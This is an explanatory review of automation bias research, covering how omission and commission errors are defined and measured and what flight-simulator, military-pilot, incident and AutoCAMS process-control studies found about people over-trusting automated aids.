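# Automation bias in aviation, luggage screening, process control and mammography: what the studies found and what they have in common

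## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to take an automated aid's output as the answer and stop looking for or weighing other available evidence. An automated aid alerts a person, marks a location, or recommends a diagnosis or an action, but the person makes the decision. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described the bias as the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

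The idea came from cockpit research, much of it for NASA, and has since spread well beyond aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about algorithmic advice in hiring, uses the same wording for its formal definition.

That wording does not require a mistake. A pilot who never looks at the gauges because the warning system has always been right shows the bias on every flight, though it does no harm until the system fails. Some writers use the term differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, apply it to the errors themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes excessive reliance in its definition, in which users "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". It seems better to distinguish the tendency from the errors, because the errors are the evidence for the tendency but can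 also have other causes.

### Alerts and recommendations

Automated aids can alert people that something needs attention, or make a recommendation by naming the problem or proposing what to do about it. Many do both, such as a cockpit display that shows an engine fire warning and lists the steps for shutting the engine down.

People can take an alerting aid's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. For example, a car may have a lamp that lights up when a tyre loses pressure. If the sensor fails and a tyre goes soft, the lamp stays dark, and a driver who would once have glanced at the tyres before a long trip may drive off without looking. This is an omission error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, the final report on four years of this research for NASA, as a failure to notice a problem because an aid has failed to detect it.

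Errors are easier to see when an aid recommends an action. Suppose a navigation system directs a driver into a street with a "road closed" sign at the corner, and the driver turns in anyway. This is a commission error: the person follows the aid although it is wrong and contrary evidence is available. The person may have seen that evidence and discounted it, or may never have looked.

The two jobs and the two errors do not match perfectly. A false alarm can also produce a commission error, because an alarm usually implies that somebody should act. Skitka's definition therefore covers warnings as well as directives. The type of error depends on whether the aid stayed silent or gave wrong output, not on the harm that follows. A radiologist who misses a cancer after accepting an aid's wrong suggestion that the image is harmless has made a commission error, even though the miss looks like an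 omission.

### Checking, complying and relying

Verification means checking independent information that would show whether the aid is right. The driver, for example, can look at the tyre or the sign. Reading the same lamp twice is not verification, and neither is checking a second display that takes its signal from the same broken sensor.

Complacency is monitoring or checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. An operator who seldom checks an aid that almost never fails may be using time well, so judging whether someone is complacent requires a standard for how much checking would have been right. Researchers long treated complacency as a problem of people who monitor an automated process, and automation bias as a problem of people who take advice from an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and bias in human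 use of automation* and concluded that the two phenomena overlap and that attention plays the central role in each.

Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the aid alarms, from reliance, which is holding back when it stays silent. With a smoke detector, compliance is getting out of bed when it sounds and reliance is sleeping soundly when it doesn't. Both are sensible responses to a good detector, but compliance leads to commission errors when the alarm is false, and reliance leads to omission errors when there is a fire and no alarm. In principle, a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Somebody whose detector goes off whenever they make toast may stop getting up for it but still count on it to sound in a real fire.

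### Four kinds of work

Researchers have studied automation bias most closely in four kinds of work, which differ in what the person could look at instead of the automated aid.

A pilot sees displays of speed, altitude, heading and engine state, along with a panel or screen for warnings. An automated aid monitors the aircraft's systems, announces faults and often lists a response. The pilot can check the aid against the gauges and the sound and feel of the aircraft. Looking at a gauge takes only a second or two, but the pilot has to do it while flying. Students in Skitka's laboratory version also had to divide their attention. They used a joystick to hold a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and an automated monitoring aid posted messages in one corner of the screen.

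An airport screener sees an X-ray image of each bag, in which objects overlap and often lie at awkward angles. The aid sounds an alarm or draws a frame around a shape that resembles a weapon or an explosive. The screener's independent evidence is the image itself. Opening the bag would show whether it contains a threat, but this holds up the line, and a screener who is not suspicious will not do it.

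Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, simulated control-room work with AutoCAMS 2.0, in which engineering students supervised the mostly automated life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system has five subsystems (oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity) and nine possible malfunctions, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When something breaks, a master alarm comes on and an automated aid may supply a diagnosis. The operator must find the cause and send the right repair order. Tank levels, flow meters and history graphs provide independent evidence, but each stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then opens for only ten seconds. For most faults, two to four of these readings are enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis.

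Radiologists screen for breast cancer by reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Older software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marks only the areas that look suspicious. Newer AI systems can suggest a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram is. The independent evidence is again the image, sometimes compared with the woman's earlier mammograms.

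Pilots and control-room operators can usually check the aid against a reading that shows whether it is right, which takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Screeners and radiologists have no such reading, so to verify the aid they must do the whole visual search themselves, and they may still be unsure afterward. This difference affects how strong a conclusion a given error rate supports.

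### What an experiment must contain

An error made while using an aid does not by itself show automation bias, because people also make errors without aids. The case may have been so hard that nearly everyone would get it wrong, and aids tend to fail on hard cases too, so a person and an aid can make the same mistake independently. Or the person may have had no other evidence to consult, in which case following the aid was the best available guess.

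To rule these out, an experimenter needs an aid that is wrong at known moments. Good aids seldom fail on their own, so the experimenter plants the errors. In Skitka's study, student participants faced 100 events over eight simulated flights. The aid missed six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Planted errors also need a run of correct output before them, or participants will have no reason to trust the aid. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the suggested category was right for the first 10 images, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. An error rate of 30 per cent yields plenty of data, but most people would not put up with such a poor aid at work, and they might trust a better one more.

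Participants must also have access to contrary evidence and know how reliable it is. Skitka told the students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the other instruments were always accurate. When she asked afterwards, everyone in the aided group remembered that the instruments were accurate, so a student who followed the aid against the gauges could not justify it by saying the gauges might have been wrong.

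Finally, the experiment needs something to compare the errors with, such as an unaided baseline, which is performance on the same cases without the aid. Half of Skitka's 80 students had no aid and faced the same six unannounced events, and they missed far fewer of them than the aided students. Without that group, the aided students' misses could have looked like ordinary lapses by people busy with a joystick.

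Researchers can also measure the checking directly. In the AutoCAMS simulation, operators must click to see each reading, which leaves a record of what they opened before accepting a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues can therefore separate people who err because they never opened the relevant readings from people who opened them and followed the aid anyway. They divide the second group into those who knowingly discounted the contradiction and those who looked at the reading without taking it in. An error count alone would not distinguish these groups.

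### Counting the errors

In tasks where people search for targets, the hit rate is the share of real targets that the person or the aid reports. The false alarm rate is the share of target-free cases reported as having a target. Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain a target.

In this example, with invented figures, two comparable groups of screeners judge the same 100 bags, one group with an aid and one without. Twenty bags contain a prohibited item, so prevalence is 20 per cent. The aid alarms on 15 of those 20, a hit rate of 75 per cent, and on 10 of the 80 harmless bags, a false alarm rate of 12.5 per cent. Screener errors are averages per person.

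| Bags | Number | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited item, aid alarms | 15 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Prohibited item, aid silent | 5 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| No item, aid alarms | 10 | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| No item, aid silent | 70 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| All bags | 100 | 13 | 12 | −1 |

Overall, the aid helps a little. The screeners' hit rate rises from 75 to 80 per cent, their false alarm rate stays at 10 per cent, and they make one error fewer. The influence of the aid's mistakes appears only in the two middle rows, where the aid is wrong. Aided screeners miss 4 of the 5 items the aid fails to flag, but unaided screeners miss 2 of the same 5, so the omission effect is the difference, 40 percentage points, rather than 80. Aided screeners stop 6 of the 10 harmless bags on which the aid alarms and unaided screeners stop 2, so the commission effect is also 40 points.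 Altogether, aided screeners make the same error as the aid ten times, and four of those errors would have happened without it.

Skitka did not compute a difference of this kind for commission errors, reasoning that nobody can follow a wrong instruction from an aid that isn't there. This is reasonable for gauges, since few people would press a reset button while every gauge reads normal. In image tasks, however, people raise false alarms even without an aid, so the unaided false alarm rate has to be subtracted.

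Even the six remaining errors are not all due to bias. In this example, the aid is right in 15 of its 25 alarms (60 per cent), and 70 of the 75 bags that raise no alarm are harmless (93 per cent). A screener who studies the image carefully and still can't decide should therefore lean towards the aid, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. Some of the extra errors come from this sensible use of imperfect information. To call the rest automation bias, one needs a sign that the screeners examined the images less, or gave the aid more weight than its accuracy justified.

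How much weight is justified depends heavily on prevalence. Write h for the aid's hit rate, f for its false alarm rate and p for prevalence. The chance that an alarm is true is then

h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p)).

With the aid above and a prevalence of 20 per cent, 60 per cent of alarms are true, as already mentioned. If only 1 bag in 100 contains a prohibited item, less than 6 per cent of the same aid's alarms are true, while 99.7 per cent of the bags it passes without an alarm contain no prohibited item. A careful screener should then comply less with the alarms and rely more on their absence. Laboratory results obtained with many targets therefore do not carry over directly to a checkpoint or a screening clinic, where targets are rare.

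Some recent studies use each participant as their own baseline instead of a separate unaided group. The participant judges a case alone, sees the aid's output, then answers again. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on software that supports pathologists, takes this approach from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues and counts "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. The advantage is that the first answer shows the person was right before seeing the advice. But asking for that answer also makes people examine the case before the aid can influence them, and the original definition of automation bias concerns people who skip that step. The method may well understate the bias in work where the aid's output is on the screen from the start.

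This measure also cannot detect omission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares a sample from the United States Military Academy with the general public, codes a switch to incorrect AI advice as automation bias and acknowledges this limit. Its participants always received some output from the system, so they could not have taken a lack of output as a sign that nothing was wrong.

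## Flight tasks: acting on a wrong warning and missing an unannounced fault

In a flight simulator, an experimenter can trigger a false warning or suppress a real one, and leave evidence of the error in plain view. Pilots know what that evidence means, so ignorance does not explain why they overlook it. The first experiments involved engine fires.

### The wrong engine

Pilots deal with an emergency by working through a checklist, traditionally a printed one. Newer electronic versions can sense the state of the aircraft and mark steps as done. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave professional crews a simulated engine fire and planted an error in the electronic list, an instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75 per cent followed the instruction although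 other cockpit indicators contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

A quarter of the people who used the traditional checklist also chose the wrong engine, so the situation was evidently confusing in itself. The electronic checklist therefore accounts for only about 50 of the 75 percentage points of error among the crews who used it. Those crews also discussed less of the available information before they acted. I think this is better evidence of automation bias than the error rates, because the definition requires that people cut their search for information short.

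### A fire warning with no fire

Six years later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 professional pilots who were used to "glass cockpits", in which screens replace most of the dials. Each pilot flew alone. The route ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). At one point the engine indication and crew alerting system, a screen that shows engine readings and warning messages, displayed a warning of an engine fire that did not exist.

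Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, which is more preparation than an airline would give. None of the five confirmed the message, but all the pilots shut the engine down.

On a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By their own standard, they had acted on too little evidence. It might still make sense to act on a single warning that is usually right, since ignoring a real fire may lose the aircraft while an unnecessary shutdown loses the use of one engine, but the pilots did not give this reason. Aviation Today suggests another explanation, that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the computer. This is plausible,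 but the experiment did not test it.

All 25 participants made the error, but with a sample that small the true rate could be a little under 90 per cent. Also, no comparison group flew the same scenario without the warning screen. That matters little for this error, since hardly anyone would shut down a healthy engine unprompted.

### Remembering signs that were not there

When the pilots described how they had decided, 67 per cent recalled at least one confirming sign of fire that the simulator had never shown. Mosier and colleagues thought the pilots "remembered" these signs because they expected them to accompany an engine fire.

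This could have happened in at least two ways. A pilot may have looked at the panel expecting a fire indication and misread it. Or he may never have looked, and filled in the gap later, when someone asked him for his reasons and he knew what good reasons would sound like. We can't tell which happened from a description given after the flight, though the remedies differ. A display that is harder to misread would help in the first case, while in the second the pilot needs a reason to look.

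The finding also complicates Jovchevski and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong automation bias. They call the bias weak when people follow the aid without consulting evidence within easy reach, and strong when people know of the contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway. In their view, weak bias is close to negligence, while strong bias means that the person has deferred to the machine. A pilot with a false memory fits neither description well, because he remembers checking the evidence and finding that it agreed with the aid.

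Asking people whether they verified an aid's output is a poor way for researchers to find out. The AutoCAMS simulation instead logs which readings participants open, so the record does not depend on their memory.

### Faults that nobody announced

The same 25 pilots also faced failures that triggered no message. The automation carried out a setting incorrectly, such as a commanded change of altitude, and only the ordinary flight displays showed the error. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures, though the sample is too small to support an estimate more precise than "about half". The study had no unaided group, so it is impossible to know how many of the faults pilots would have caught without the automation.

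Skitka, Mosier and Burdick supplied the missing comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the journal version of the student experiment that the previous section used to explain method. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18. In other words, the aided group caught 59 per cent of the unannounced events and the unaided group caught 97 per cent. (Skitka's final report to NASA gives 65 per cent for the aided group in its discussion, but that does not fit its own average of 2.44 misses.)

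The unaided students, who had to look for these events themselves, found nearly all of them, so the events were not subtle. The same students did much worse on the 88 ordinary events, with about 82 per cent correct responses. The scoring is probably part of the reason, since any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing a critical event. But the rule was the same for both groups, so it can't explain why aided students missed 38 percentage points more of the six critical events.

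Commission errors were more common still. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, or about 65 per cent. Of the 39 students in this analysis, nine followed all six, another nine followed five, and only one followed none. Any account of the bias has to allow for this variation between students.

Skitka ran a second experiment on a shorter version of the task, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Across all conditions, they missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events (31 per cent) and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions (54 per cent). Both rates were lower than in the first experiment but of similar size, so the original result was not peculiar to one group of undergraduates.

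### What the aid was worth to the students

Students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses across all 100 events against 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they averaged 83.03 against 71.85, a gain of about 11 that outweighed their losses on the other 12. The unaided group would do better if the aid failed often enough.

Skitka points out that the aided students performed almost exactly at the level of the aid, which was right on 88 of the 100 events. They followed the aid most of the time but did not simply copy it. They got about five events wrong where the aid was right and about five and a half right where it was wrong, and these differences nearly cancelled out.

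The aid did not bring the benefits designers usually hope for. Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between the groups, although the joystick task demanded the most constant attention and should have improved if the aid had relieved students of watching the gauges. The aided students also did not find the work easier or report less effort.

The students also underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought it announced 81 per cent of events and gave correct instructions 82 per cent of the time, when both figures were really 94 per cent. Their estimates show that they did not believe the aid was infallible, and they knew that the gauges were always right, but they still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

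Skitka also correlated the errors with the students' questionnaire answers. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds (0.44 for omission errors, 0.66 for commission errors). So did students who believed that it made them more accurate (0.44 and 0.59). Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid gave wrong instructions made fewer errors (−0.35 and −0.44).

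As Skitka's table labels the measures, the students who estimated more failures by the aid, and so thought it less reliable, made fewer errors. Skitka calls this pattern "somewhat contradictory" because she reads it the other way, as meaning that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The pattern does not show that distrust protected the students, because they answered the questionnaire after the flights. Those who checked carefully may have caught the aid making mistakes and thought less of it as a result.

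### Advice that is hard to check in time

Some advice in the cockpit concerns a choice between plans, and then no single instrument reading shows whether it is right.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied 30 airline pilots who had to reroute flights already under way, for instance to avoid bad weather. The pilots worked with different versions of a planning program. In the least automated version, they sketched a route and the computer worked out its consequences. In the most automated version, the computer proposed a route as soon as there was a problem. Its model of the world was incomplete, so some of its proposals were poor. Pilots who received a proposal at the outset explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to settle on a poor route.

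The sketching version is the baseline, so the experiment compares more help with less and has no unaided group, which suits the question well enough. It also shows that the aid can cause harm before there is anything to check. A pilot who starts with a blank map has to think about what a good route would need, while one who starts with a finished route judges that route and may find nothing obviously wrong with it. To verify it properly he would have to do the planning himself, which puts him in much the same position as a screener looking at an X-ray image.

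Icing adds time pressure. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but the right response to one kind of stall makes the other worse. For a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. For a tailplane stall, he pulls back on the controls and reduces power. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each, with ice forming on the way down. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had one that showed them how to respond. On some approaches the aid was wrong. The experimenters counted stalls and early buffets, the shaking that warns of a stall.

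| Condition | Approaches with a stall | Approaches with an early buffet |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 30.00% | 20.56% |
| Aid correct | 18.08% | 7.87% |
| Aid wrong | 88.89% | 73.61% |

A correct aid reduced the stall rate by 12 percentage points, and a wrong one raised it by 59. The wrong aid did more harm with the display that gave commands than with the one that only showed where the ice was.

Bias accounts for only part of the 59-point difference. Unaided pilots stalled on 30 per cent of approaches, so the evidence was difficult to read, and some of the extra stalls happened because pilots sensibly relied on the aid in doubtful cases. Still, the unaided pilots avoided a stall 70 per cent of the time using only the feel of the aircraft and its instruments. Pilots with a wrong aid had the same information but avoided a stall only 11 per cent of the time, so most of them must have had usable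 evidence that they did not use, or did not use soon enough.

"Soon enough" matters because the researchers here counted stalls, whereas those in the engine experiments counted decisions. A pilot who obeys a wrong command for a few seconds may notice that the aircraft is responding badly too late to prevent a stall, and he is then counted with the pilots who never noticed. The figure of 88.89 per cent therefore measures how dangerous the wrong advice was, and it probably overstates how many pilots accepted that advice to the end.

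Jovchevski and colleagues go further and don't count an error as automation bias if the operator's workload was unreasonable, even if contrary evidence was available, because nobody could have been expected to use it. This seems right for assigning blame but is less useful for prediction, since an airline wants to know how often crews will follow a wrong command, whether or not they can reasonably be blamed for it.

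### Flying experience and a choice between a human and an AI

Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 1998 experiment for the finding that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones. All 25 participants were professionals, so "inexperienced" is relative. Years of flying with automation that worked might have taught the experienced pilots that looking is usually unnecessary. The difference might also reflect age, or the type of aircraft a pilot had come from. Experience was not assigned by the experimenters, and a sample of 25 is too small to separate these possibilities.

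The pilots missed 55 per cent of unannounced faults and the students 41 per cent. All the pilots followed the false fire warning, while the students followed about 65 per cent of wrong instructions. These rates are hard to compare directly, because a fire warning is far more alarming than an instruction to press a reset button, and the faults differed too. But the pilots made both kinds of error despite their professional training.

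Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, also examined the role of experience. Their participants, all men, were 37 French student military pilots (average age 24) and 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons (average age 38). The scenario was close air support, in which aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops. On each of 64 trials, the participant read a description of a target and saw two aerial images that fitted it but showed different places. One image came from a human controller, a soldier who guides the aircraft from the ground, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. A label gave the reliability of each source as 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. The participant had five seconds to choose an image.

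Marchand and colleagues expected the older, more experienced group to favour the AI when the labels were equal, and the students to have no preference. The table shows how often each group chose the human controller.

| Stated reliability | Student pilots | Operational crew |
|---|---|---|
| Controller more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Both groups mostly chose whichever source had the higher label. When the labels were equal, the operational crew clearly preferred the human. The students leaned the same way, but their 60 per cent was not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.07). The difference between the groups was not significant either (p = 0.08), so the equal-label data do not fully support the abstract's claim that experts had the stronger preference.

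Participants also leaned towards the human when the two sources were labelled as differently reliable. Students chose the less reliable source 24 per cent of the time when it was the AI and 37 per cent of the time when it was the controller. For the operational crew, the figures were 11 and 28 per cent. Judged by the labels alone, these choices were mistakes, and more of them came from using the AI too little than from using it too much.

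Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent in their experiment and suggest that it tends to weaken with modern systems. The first claim is true only in their sense of the term, which includes preferring an automated source to a human one. They could hardly have found the bias in the sense used here, because they had balanced the images so that neither was more likely to attract a choice, and the participants had no instrument that would have shown which source was wrong. The experiment measures which source people prefer to believe when they can't check. A pilot who always prefers a human controller to an automated source might still shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning when there is no controller to ask.

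There are other reasons to be cautious about the second claim. The participants read the reliability off a label and had no experience of using either source, whereas the students in Skitka's experiment had seen the aid give a run of correct output before it went wrong. The operational crew had also flown real missions of this type, so they may have trusted a kind of colleague they knew. Marchand and colleagues acknowledge that explanation, and add that the high stakes of the scenario may have put people off the AI. The experiment does show that military aircrew don't automatically prefer a source because it is labelled "AI".

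### Cases from service

These errors happen on real flights as well as in simulators, but service records provide only individual cases. They can't show how often the errors occur, because nobody knows on how many flights a pilot noticed the same unannounced fault.

Incident reports are the largest source. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. In a familiar kind of report, the autopilot did not level off at the selected altitude while the crew, expecting it to, looked elsewhere. Such reports come from people who noticed the error, or learned of it from a controller, and then chose to write in. They also depend on memory, which can be wrong, as it was for the pilots who recalled signs of a fire that never appeared. Broad accident statistics help little. Marchand and colleagues repeat a common estimate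 that human error contributes to 70 to 80 per cent of air accidents, but this covers mistakes of every kind, with no separate figure for automation bias.

Flight recorders let accident investigators establish what the instruments displayed. Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three passengers died. The aircraft had been too high on the approach. To correct this, the pilot selected an autopilot mode and then moved the thrust levers to idle, not realising that this combination stopped the autothrottle from controlling the speed. The displays showed the speed falling to more than 30 knots below the target of 137 knots, but a low-speed alert sounded only about 11 seconds before impact.

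The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the accident (2014) found that the crew had not monitored the airspeed sufficiently, probably because of expectancy, increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Outside the laboratory, automation bias tends to appear alongside other causes like these. The lapse resembles an omission error because nothing alerted the crew to the problem until it was nearly too late, but complacency is the more exact term because the autothrottle controls the thrust itself instead of advising the crew. The approach can't be repeated with a rested crew, so we can't tell how much of the lapse was due to the automation.

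A case from the 2003 Iraq War comes nearer to a commission error, although it happened on the ground. US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three airmen. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators followed the classification even though they had seen that some of the displays were incorrect. If so, this was the strong form of the bias, in which people know of reasons to doubt the system and act on its output anyway. By their criterion, though, whether the case counts as automation bias at all depends on whether the crews had time to do anything else.

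## Process control: how much operators check before accepting a diagnosis

In the process control of a power station or chemical plant, automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows within limits. Operators supervise, which mostly means waiting for a fault and then diagnosing it. This work suits research on automation bias because a simulation such as AutoCAMS, which imitates the life-support system of a space capsule, can log every reading that people open before they decide.

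### From the alarm to the repair

Suppose a valve in the nitrogen supply sticks and the cabin pressure starts to fall. A red master alarm comes on, a clock starts counting the seconds, and the aid immediately displays a diagnosis, such as "blocked valve". The operator can accept the diagnosis or first check it by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which plots a value over the past four minutes. Each reading closes after ten seconds, so an operator who forgets a number has to reopen it.

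Every malfunction has its own pattern of symptoms. A blocked valve and a defective sensor might both make the pressure look wrong, but only the blocked valve would cut the flow of gas. Once satisfied with a diagnosis, the operator picks a repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to keep the failed subsystem within range by hand. If the order was right, the alarm light turns green and the controllers take over again. If it was wrong, the light stays red, and the operator has to continue the manual work while finding the right order and waiting for a second repair. Accepting a wrong diagnosis therefore adds at least a minute of work.

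The operator has two side tasks. They must record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click as fast as possible on an icon that appears once or twice a minute at unpredictable moments. Checking a diagnosis leaves less time for these tasks.

In each experiment, engineering students practised diagnosing faults without the aid for about four hours before using it, so they knew how to check its diagnoses. The researchers also told them that the aid could fail and warned them to check.

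### The verification score

To judge how well people check, researchers first have to decide how much checking a diagnosis needs. Manzey and colleagues analysed the task fault by fault and listed the readings that would settle whether each diagnosis was right. The verification score is the share of those readings that the operator opened between the alarm and the repair order:

verification score = needed readings opened / readings needed

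Suppose the aid diagnoses a leaking nitrogen valve, and four readings are enough to confirm or rule this out: the nitrogen tank level, the nitrogen flow, the oxygen flow and the pressure graph. The operator opens the tank level, the nitrogen flow, the pressure graph and the humidity graph, and then orders the repair. The operator has checked three of the four needed readings, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75. The humidity graph doesn't count because it is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

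The hardest faults have two possible causes, and operators can't tell them apart from the readings alone. They have to open two readings and make two control interventions to see how the system responds. An operator who opens both readings but skips the interventions has taken two of the four steps and scores 0.5.

A score of 1 means a complete check and 0 means none, but the risk of error does not necessarily fall evenly as the score rises. If only the oxygen flow reading contradicted the aid, the operator who scored 0.75 without checking it was no more likely to notice than one who checked nothing.

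Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Manzey and colleagues distinguish strictly necessary readings from a larger set of relevant ones, which are useful for a cross-check. Earlier work from the same laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology divided by the relevant readings, which seems to lower the scores. Both versions treat a full check of every diagnosis as the standard, although a sensible operator with other work to do might check less.

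### Training with missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing real failures in training protects people better than a warning alone. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. All were warned that the aid might fail. For about half of the students, it then failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure they knew. For the others, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

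In the test, all the students supervised the system for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid announced and diagnosed the first nine correctly. It did not announce the tenth or the thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the last. An omission error meant that a value left its target range completely before the student noticed anything.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
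| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

Warning students that the aid could fail had little effect by itself. Students who had only been warned looked at the system less often while the aid was silent, and most missed the first fault it failed to announce. After that one failure, they did about as well as the others.

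The 80 per cent can't be an exact share of the whole group. A rate of 18.2 per cent fits two students out of 11, which leaves 12 in the group that was only warned, and no whole number out of 12 makes 80 per cent, though eight out of ten does. If Bahner and colleagues left out two students, the rate for all 12 was between 67 per cent (if both noticed the fault) and 83 per cent (if neither did). Either figure is far above 18 per cent, so the difference between the groups remains, but in groups this small a few students can change the rates a lot.

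Students who caught the first unannounced fault had not opened significantly more readings in the quiet periods than students who missed it. The training group as a whole checked readings more often and missed less, but it isn't clear that the extra checking helped any particular student catch a fault.

### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

On the last fault, 74 per cent of the students ordered the repair that the aid wrongly proposed. The aid had already failed to report two faults during the test, and nearly half of the students had seen it miss two more in training. The error was about equally common in both groups. The students still trusted the aid's diagnoses even though they had learned not to rely on it to report every fault.

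Bahner and colleagues then compared students' verification scores on the first nine faults. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis averaged 0.89, and those who later followed it averaged 0.49. The aid had not yet given anyone a wrong diagnosis, in training or in the test, so the scores reflect habits that existed before the error. That makes them better evidence than a score taken on the fault itself. The result is still a correlation, though, and one of the two groups had only about six people. Students who had learned the system less well, or cared less about the task, might both check less and err more.

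About 80 per cent of the participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked it fully, but the other 20 per cent had opened every reading needed to refute it.

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had already run the reverse of this experiment, in which the failures in training were wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that students who experienced these failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. So people learned to guard against the kind of failure they had experienced. Bahner and colleagues compare this with Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, and conclude that training should include failures of every function that an aid performs. This seems right, and it suggests that one dramatic failure in a training course is unlikely to produce general caution.

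According to Manzey and colleagues, 21 per cent of the participants in that earlier work followed a wrong diagnosis, which is five of the 24. Training probably explains part of the gap between 21 and 74 per cent, because some of the earlier participants had met wrong diagnoses during training and none of the later ones had. But it can't easily explain the whole gap. If the earlier groups were of equal size and all five errors came from the group without such training, that group's rate was still only 42 per cent.

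### Three aids with the same diagnosis

Neither experiment tested a group without an aid, so some of the errors might have happened anyway. Manzey and colleagues included such a group. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14, one with no aid and three with aids that automated different amounts of the work. The simplest aid gave only a diagnosis. Another also listed actions for the student to carry out. The most automated aid carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis.

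The students worked through five 40-minute blocks. None of them had an aid in the first or last block. In the middle three blocks, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

| What the aid did | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Average time to the correct repair order |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 28.3 seconds |
| Gave a diagnosis and a list of actions | 7 of 14 | 28.5 seconds |
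| Gave a diagnosis and acted once confirmed | 5 of 14 | 20.9 seconds |

The times come from the faults that the aids diagnosed correctly. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the critical fault correctly, so it was not hard for people with this training. With an aid, 18 of 42 got it wrong. The error rate was 43 per cent with an aid and 7 per cent without one, and the difference of 36 percentage points is the effect of the wrong advice. The comparison with unaided students makes this experiment the firmest evidence of commission errors in process control, although only 14 students worked without an aid.

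The degree of automation made no significant difference to commission errors. But in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, a wrong display did more harm when it showed pilots what to do than when it showed only where the ice was. The results may differ partly because the three AutoCAMS aids all presented the diagnosis in the same way. They differed in what happened after the student accepted it, and by then the error had been made. With 14 people in each group, the AutoCAMS experiment could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

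The degree of automation did affect checking in one respect. On the hardest faults, students with the most automated aid completed fewer of the necessary steps than the others. They usually opened the readings but left out the control interventions. Theirs was the only aid that spared students manual control after the repair order, and Manzey and colleagues suspect that the students carried the habit of not intervening over into their checking. These students also accepted diagnoses faster than the others, although accepting a diagnosis was equally easy for everyone.

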